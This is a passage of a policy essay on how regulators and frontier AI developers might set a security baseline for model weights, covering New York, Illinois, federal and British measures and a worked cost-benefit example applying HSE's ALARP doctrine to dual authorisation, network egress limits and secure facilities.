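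New York may be better placed than California to go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department has broad authority to make rules under the Act. The department already has experience writing detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, inspecting compliance and enforcing them. It could perhaps specify what a detailed description of weight security must contain. Its power to require particular controls is less certain, because the Act mainly concerns disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* interprets the Act as implying that regulators care more about having companies demonstrate safety publicly than about dictating how they achieve it.

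### An audit against the company's own promises

New York's legislators dropped a third-party audit requirement from earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which became the first law in the United States to require audits of large frontier developers when the governor signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a framework in the same words as California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists protections for weights among the ten topics the framework must address from January 2028.

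The audits also begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether the company has met its obligations under the law, and assess its internal controls for meeting them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on the law's framework requirements. Since the law does not set a security standard, the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its own framework.

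This can produce perverse results. Suppose one developer promises to install critical updates within 90 days and does so, while another promises 7 days and takes 10. The auditor would pass the first and fail the second, although the second is far more secure, and developers would learn to promise less. The audit would work much better if Illinois, or another authority, first recognised a list of measures that every framework had to include.

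Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Disclosure is a poor substitute for a standard here. An investor who misjudges a company loses their own money, but most of the people a stolen model might harm have no dealings with the developer, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful one. The company is also often allowed to redact the details they would need.

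Even so, the Illinois audit would establish whether a company does what it claims, which California and New York have no clear way of checking. A regulator elsewhere could use the results as evidence that a measure is feasible if the auditor examined the measure itself and not just the paperwork.

### Federal contracts and exports

The federal government has more direct ways to impose a standard because it buys AI systems and controls exports. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 required the Defense Department to develop a framework for securing the AI it acquires, including model weights. The framework must cover insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and build on existing documents such as NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53. The department would then write the requirements into its contracts.

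This is the American measure most likely to lead to a named standard backed by an authority. It is unclear whether the department has finished the framework. A contract requirement binds only companies that want the contract, and this one might cover only the systems the department buys. But most leading developers want government work, and other regulators could recognise a set of controls written for the department's suppliers.

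An earlier export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, went further in one respect. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025. It brought the weights of the most capable closed models under export controls and appears to have made the storage of exported weights subject to security conditions based on FedRAMP High, whose controls come from SP 800-53. If so, an American regulator briefly chose a NIST-based standard for frontier weights. But the rule covered copies held abroad, so a developer could have owed more protection to a copy in a foreign data centre than to the original at home.

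The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule is therefore little evidence that the standard was workable. It does show that a regulator can apply a general security standard to weights without waiting for one written for AI, though the high NIST list has the gaps already described.

The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could help with weight security, but the reported terms include no standard for the auditor to apply, so the accord shares the Illinois law's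 weakness and lacks its penalties.

### Britain's code and the ETSI standard

Britain, where HSE's doctrine comes from, has an official code on AI security, but no authority applies it to frontier weights. The government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles for organisations, from small businesses to frontier developers, that build or run any kind of AI system. It calls for developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential.

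That is a loosely defined outcome. The code does not specify how many people may have access, which attackers the developer should expect, or when a model needs stronger protection. Its other principles, on matters such as tracking assets, securing infrastructure and suppliers, and testing, would also help to protect weights. They would suit the ordinary parts of a baseline, but they apply in the same way to a frontier model and a customer service chatbot.

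ETSI, a European standards body, based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code in 2025 and later developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The wording on weights is essentially the same. The label "European standard" could mislead, because a standard gives a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission has requested it for that purpose and published a reference to it.

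The British code and the ETSI standard are the kinds of document that HSE may recognise as good practice, but their lack of detail is the larger obstacle. If a regulator recognised the requirement for "proportionate protections" as it stands, a developer could satisfy it only by arguing about what was proportionate, which would again mean weighing costs against benefits.

### Standards and the authorities behind them

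The table lists what each authority has accepted. "Outcome" means a result that the developer must achieve by measures of its own choosing.

| Document or standard | What it provides on weights | Authority that has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, final text | An outcome chosen by the developer, with listed measures or alternatives | European Commission and the board of member states, as a way to demonstrate compliance but not as conclusive evidence |
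| RAND SL3 | A named outcome and a list of measures | None; the EU's third draft required the outcome, but the final code only mentions RAND's report as guidance |
| Developers' frameworks under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Disclosure, and a duty to keep to what the developer discloses | None as sufficient; the states enforce whatever the developer has written |
| Security framework under section 1513 | Controls for AI that the Defense Department acquires, building on NIST documents | Defense Department, for its own contracts, once the framework is in force |
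| FedRAMP High under the 2025 export rule | A named standard, apparently for weights held abroad | Commerce Department, until it abandoned the rule |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, with no reported standard for weights | None; voluntary |
| British code and ETSI standard | A general outcome, "proportionate protections" | The British government and ETSI as publishers; no regulator as satisfying a legal duty to protect frontier weights |

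## Building the baseline and arguing beyond it: a worked example

A developer can't wait for a regulator to name a standard before deciding how to protect its weights. If it wants to follow HSE's order, with good practice first and cost-benefit analysis second, it must first decide whether any good practice exists. If none does, the developer weighs costs and benefits from the start under HSE's exception, and every measure is open to dispute.

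### Whether good practice for weights exists

HSE's definition suggests that there is not yet any relevant good practice for securing frontier weights, because a regulator must have judged and recognised the practice, and none has done so. The most likely sources of a standard, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, are also unfinished. Experts disagree even about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Anyone who calls either position good practice is setting a legal minimum without the authority to do so.

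The case for yes starts from the fact that weights sit on computers, which people have been securing for decades. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations. Many also understood that organisations outside AI already use many of the measures at the lower levels. HSE accepts established practice even when it is unwritten, so a developer that left its servers without security updates could hardly excuse itself by saying that no standard for AI existed. This argument is sound, but it covers mainly the measures that stop ordinary criminals.

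A middle position is to judge each measure separately, because some are established even though no complete standard is. HSE's wording supports this. Its major hazards division notes that good practice may exist but be "of insufficient scope to fully meet the ALARP standard", which would make little sense if good practice had to be complete to count. NIST (2026) takes a similar approach in an outline of its first AI overlay, proposing to assume that an organisation already has the moderate NIST baseline in place and then to add what AI requires. On the middle position, a developer must implement the established measures now and can argue about cost only for the rest.

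The problem with the middle position is that measures tend to become established because they are cheap and familiar. A list of established measures will be weakest against insiders and intelligence services, and RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not offset a gap in another. A regulator should therefore weigh the contested measures and add some of them without waiting for agreement. But the gaps do not justify reconsidering measures that nobody seriously disputes.

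The middle position seems the best of the three, with one concession to those who answer no. Any list that a developer or an outside body draws up is provisional until an authority recognises it. It can guide decisions and give an assessor something to check, but it does not yet have the force that HSE gives to good practice.

### Seven steps

HSE's steps for high hazards assume that the duty holder can find the relevant good practice. For model weights, finding it takes most of the effort, so the procedure needs more detail on that step.

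1. Name the asset and the attacker. The asset includes every copy of the weights, and a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a copy with only four bits for each weight can still perform decently, and that part of a model built from many specialised "experts" might be dangerous by itself. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. The attacker should be one of RAND's five classes or someone described just as definitely.
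2. List the measures in each candidate source, one to a row. The sources overlap more than their titles suggest. At SL3, RAND calls for the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. At SL4 it calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, and at SL5 for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information.
3. Keep the measures that meet the recognition conditions, and record why each of the others dropped out. Software that tries to spot malicious inputs to a model might drop out for now, because RAND considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its list.
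4. Compare the list with what is in place at every site that holds a copy. The evidence should be the setting on the machine or the lock on the door, since a written policy shows only what the developer intended.
5. Close each gap, or prove that a substitute is at least as effective against the named attacker.
6. Look for further measures, starting with the most protective, and test each for gross disproportion. HSE requires the duty holder to compare all the options with the same starting point and to adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. The cost may include only what the measure needs, with "no gold plating or deluxe measures".
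7. Set a date for reviewing the list, and name the events that would reopen it sooner. These should include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a theft or near miss, a new edition of one of the sources, proof from a rival that a measure works, and a fall in the cost of a measure the developer rejected.

Ideally, a regulator would carry out the second and third steps once for the whole industry. If developers do this themselves, each can drop inconvenient measures, so someone outside the company should at least check the recorded reasons.

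### Three measures and their price

The developer in this example and all its figures are invented, but the measures are real. It is building a new data centre for its most capable model. It estimates that a theft would do $20bn of harm, and it uses a disproportion factor of 3. It considers three measures:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Yearly benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
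|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: several people must approve each copy of the weights | $60m | 0.05 percentage points | $10m | 6 |
| B: the network blocks every connection that nobody has approved | $15m | 0.5 points | $100m | 0.15 |
| C: a facility built to the standards for classified information | $400m | 0.3 points | $60m | 6.7 |

For the approval rule (A), the benefit is 0.0005 × $20bn, or $10m a year. The developer calculates the figures for A and C on the assumption that the connection block (B) is already in place, because it would otherwise count some of the same prevented thefts twice.

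The connection block costs much less than the harm it prevents, so the developer must adopt it whatever the baseline contains. The approval rule and the secure facility (C) both have ratios above 3. The developer may refuse them on these figures if they are further measures, but must adopt them regardless of the ratios if they are in the baseline.

The approval rule comes from RAND's list for SL3. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy of the weights, for example one made to set up a new data centre. The nearest control in NIST's catalogue is dual authorisation, which is not in any of NIST's three baselines.

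In this example, $5m of the rule's $60m cost is for software and staff, and the other $55m comes from chips standing idle while a copy waits for approval. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each loses about that much in a year if it waits 45 minutes a day. When lost production weighs heavily in a decision to refuse a measure, HSE expects the company to show that scheduling the work around planned downtime would not change the result. If the developer planned its copies in advance and cut the wait to five minutes a day, the rule would cost about $11m. The ratio would fall to 1.1, and the developer would have to adopt the rule even if it were treated as a further measure.

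The estimated benefit is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and the approval rule stops nearly all thefts by any one of them acting alone. A cut of 0.05 percentage points then implies that each person has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of attempting such a theft in a given year. At 1 in 20,000, the benefit doubles, the ratio falls to 3 and the developer can no longer refuse the rule. At the 1 in 100 assumed in the earlier example of dual authorisation, the benefit would exceed $3bn a year. No personnel department can tell a 1 in 40,000 risk from a 1 in 20,000 risk, but unless the rule is in the baseline, the developer's duty depends on that difference.

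### The same developer under each baseline

The table shows what the developer would have to do, at a factor of 3, if a regulator had recognised one of the four candidates. "May refuse" means the measure is outside the baseline and fails the cost test. The last two columns include the connection block.

| Recognised baseline | Approval rule (A) | Secure facility (C) | Total yearly cost | Total cut in the yearly chance of theft |
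|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's list for SL3 | Owed | May refuse | $75m | 0.55 points |
| High NIST baseline, unaltered | May refuse | May refuse | $15m | 0.5 points |
| Rules for classified systems, as adapted by Thiergart and colleagues | Owed | Owed | $475m | 0.85 points |
| The developer's own policy | Owed only if the policy includes it | Owed only if the policy includes it | $15m to $475m | 0.5 to 0.85 points |

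Under RAND's list, the developer pays $60m more than under NIST's and can no longer let one employee copy the weights alone. It is still not required to have the secure facility, and would not be even if it moved up to SL4. At that level, RAND requires a separate room and some protection against eavesdropping, but specifically not the full protection of a facility built for classified intelligence.

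The high NIST baseline costs the least to meet of the three outside standards because it does not address insiders. Someone could add dual authorisation by tailoring the baseline, but the developer's obligation would then come from that decision rather than from the baseline itself.

The classified rules cost by far the most. Thiergart and colleagues include both measures and add that at least one person from the most heavily vetted group must help approve any operation on the weights. The facility accounts for $400m of the $475m, for a cut of 0.3 points. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to require the facility for every frontier model, and could recognise it as good practice only for models that intelligence services are likely to make a priority.

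If the baseline is the developer's own policy, a company that had promised approval by a colleague would owe the $60m, while a less careful rival would not. The first company could also save the money by deleting the promise.

The refusals at a factor of 3 are also weaker than they look. Under HSE's safeguard for uncertain inputs, a ratio may have to exceed the factor by three times or more to justify a refusal, but the approval rule's ratio exceeds it by only 2 times and the facility's by 2.2 times. HSE's major hazards division warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and estimates of theft are unlikely to be better. To refuse either measure, the developer would have to show that it had already used cautious figures. It would avoid this argument only for baseline measures, which it has no right to refuse.

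### When the choice of baseline stops mattering

At a disproportion factor of 10, the approval rule and the facility both pass the cost test, so the developer must adopt all three measures under every baseline in the table. Together they cost $475m a year and reduce the chance of theft by 0.85 percentage points. In general, the choice of baseline affects only measures whose ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the factor. Here, it stops mattering for the approval rule at a factor of 6 and for the facility at about 6.7.

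HSE's rules of thumb suggest that a factor of 10 is easier to defend than a factor of 3 for a very dangerous model. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start from figures submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its major hazards division uses at least 10 where a risk is close to being unacceptable. Most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the public. A developer could argue that the risk is low because theft is unlikely, but HSE expects the duty holder to justify a smaller factor.

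The baseline is still needed when the factor is high, because the developer supplies the other figures. If it estimates the harm at $10bn instead of $20bn, the ratios double to 12 and 13.3, and it may again refuse both measures at a factor of 10. If it estimates the harm at $45bn, it must adopt both even at a factor of 3. At a factor of 10, this developer could save $460m a year by halving an estimate of harm that nobody can check, unless both measures were in the baseline.

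Accounting choices matter less, and none of those considered here changes the outcome at a factor of 3 or 10. HSE wants future costs discounted by at least 3.5 per cent a year and future safety benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent (both 2003 figures). Discounting lowers the facility's ratio from 6.7 to about 6.0 if it costs $400m in each of ten years, but raises it to about 7.2 if the developer pays the whole $4bn at the start. HSE would also deduct from the cost any loss the developer itself avoids. If a theft would cost the developer $5bn, this deduction takes $15m a year off the cost of the facility and lowers the ratio from 6.7 to 6.4.

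### A substitute for the approval rule

Suppose the regulator has recognised RAND's list for SL3, and the developer wants to avoid the $55m of idle time. The developer proposes to let any of the 20 authorised engineers copy the weights within the data centre without a second approval. In exchange, it will install hardware that limits the data leaving the site to 50 gigabytes a year. The weights file is one terabyte, so the developer claims a thief would need 20 years to get it out.

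This is a serious proposal, because the limit is an engineering control and would also hinder outside hackers, whom the approval rule does little to stop if they never use the approved process. But the developer has to show that the new arrangement is at least as effective against an engineer acting alone, by every route the engineer might take.

The claim of 20 years is wrong even for the network. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is a tenth of the file, which would take two years to steal. Two years may still be long enough, since the model will have lost some of its value and the developer will have had time to notice the theft, but the developer should use the lower figure in its argument.

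The network is also only one way to take the weights out. An engineer who can copy them onto any machine in the building might copy them onto a portable drive and walk out. Under the approval rule, colleagues would have to agree before the engineer made the copy. Without that rule, the developer would have to block this route as well, perhaps by disabling the ports on every machine and never letting one person into the machine room alone. It would also have to ensure that no engineer could change the network limit or bypass it by connecting another cable. In effect, it would be moving the two-person requirement from copying the weights to entering the machine room and changing the network equipment. This might be cheaper, but it is a much larger project than the original proposal suggested.

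The developer would then need to test both arrangements. RAND describes suitable methods at SL3 and SL4. Outside testers receive an employee's credentials, staff start from inside the server and look for ways to get data out, and a program in the protected system continually tries to copy itself to an address on the internet. The program can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, but attempts that all use the same method are not independent tests.

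Several kinds of evidence would not be enough, and the $55m saving does not count as evidence. A record without known thefts proves little, because a theft may leave no trace. A test by outsiders without credentials does not show whether someone with credentials could steal the weights. Better alarms may only alert the developer after the weights have been stolen. More background checks would not be equivalent to dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues use to make up for the limits of private vetting.

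The regulator should refuse the original proposal because a lone engineer could still use the portable drive. The developer might do better to keep the approval rule and have a week's planned copies approved together, since RAND lets one approval cover a number of copies fixed in advance. That would remove much of the waiting, and the developer would not need to claim equivalence.

### How developers get it wrong

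A developer that picks the weakest source can look thorough because it follows a respected document exactly. In the example, adopting the high NIST baseline instead of RAND's list saves $60m a year. One sign of this is a baseline drawn entirely from a single document, with no record of the measures the developer found elsewhere and rejected. Another is a document that doesn't suit the attackers the developer expects. NIST describes its guidelines as covering the cost-effective security of information unrelated to national security. If a developer says that foreign intelligence services want its weights and then cites only the NIST baseline, it probably chose that baseline because it is cheaper to meet.

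Some developers may mistake a certificate for the security measure itself. A certificate against the high NIST baseline would not show whether the approval rule is in place, because that control is not on NIST's list. One sign of this mistake is a file of certificates and policies without a single setting, log or test result from the machines that hold the weights. RAND separates the two at SL4, where it asks for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High but says that the organisation does not necessarily need the certification. An inspector can check for the approval rule in a few minutes by asking one engineer, acting alone, to try to copy a dummy file of weights.

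A developer can also bring cost back into the argument after a regulator has recognised the list. Under RAND's list for SL3, the developer in the example might submit an analysis showing that the approval rule has a ratio of 6 against a factor of 3. The arithmetic would be right but irrelevant, because the rule is in the baseline. A developer is unlikely to argue this so openly. It might instead mark the rule as "risk accepted", postpone it every quarter, or describe a new cluster as an upgrade to an existing site to claim the concession for old plant. An inspector should be suspicious of any baseline measure that has a cost estimate but no installation date.

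The last failure develops more slowly. A developer follows every step correctly once, then keeps the same list while attackers improve. Suppose that better hacking tools and more determined spies raise the facility's effect from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Its benefit becomes $140m a year and its ratio falls to 2.9, so the developer must now adopt it even at a factor of 3 and even though it is outside the baseline. Refusing it was correct two years earlier but is now a breach, although nothing in the data centre has changed. The signs of this failure are a missed review date, the same testers reporting the same results each year, and estimates that nobody has revised since the developer released a much more capable model. The developer should therefore record, beside each measure it refuses, the figure that would reverse the decision. For the facility, at a factor of 3, that figure is a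 cut of about 0.67 points, and reviewers can check whether the facility's estimated effect has reached it.
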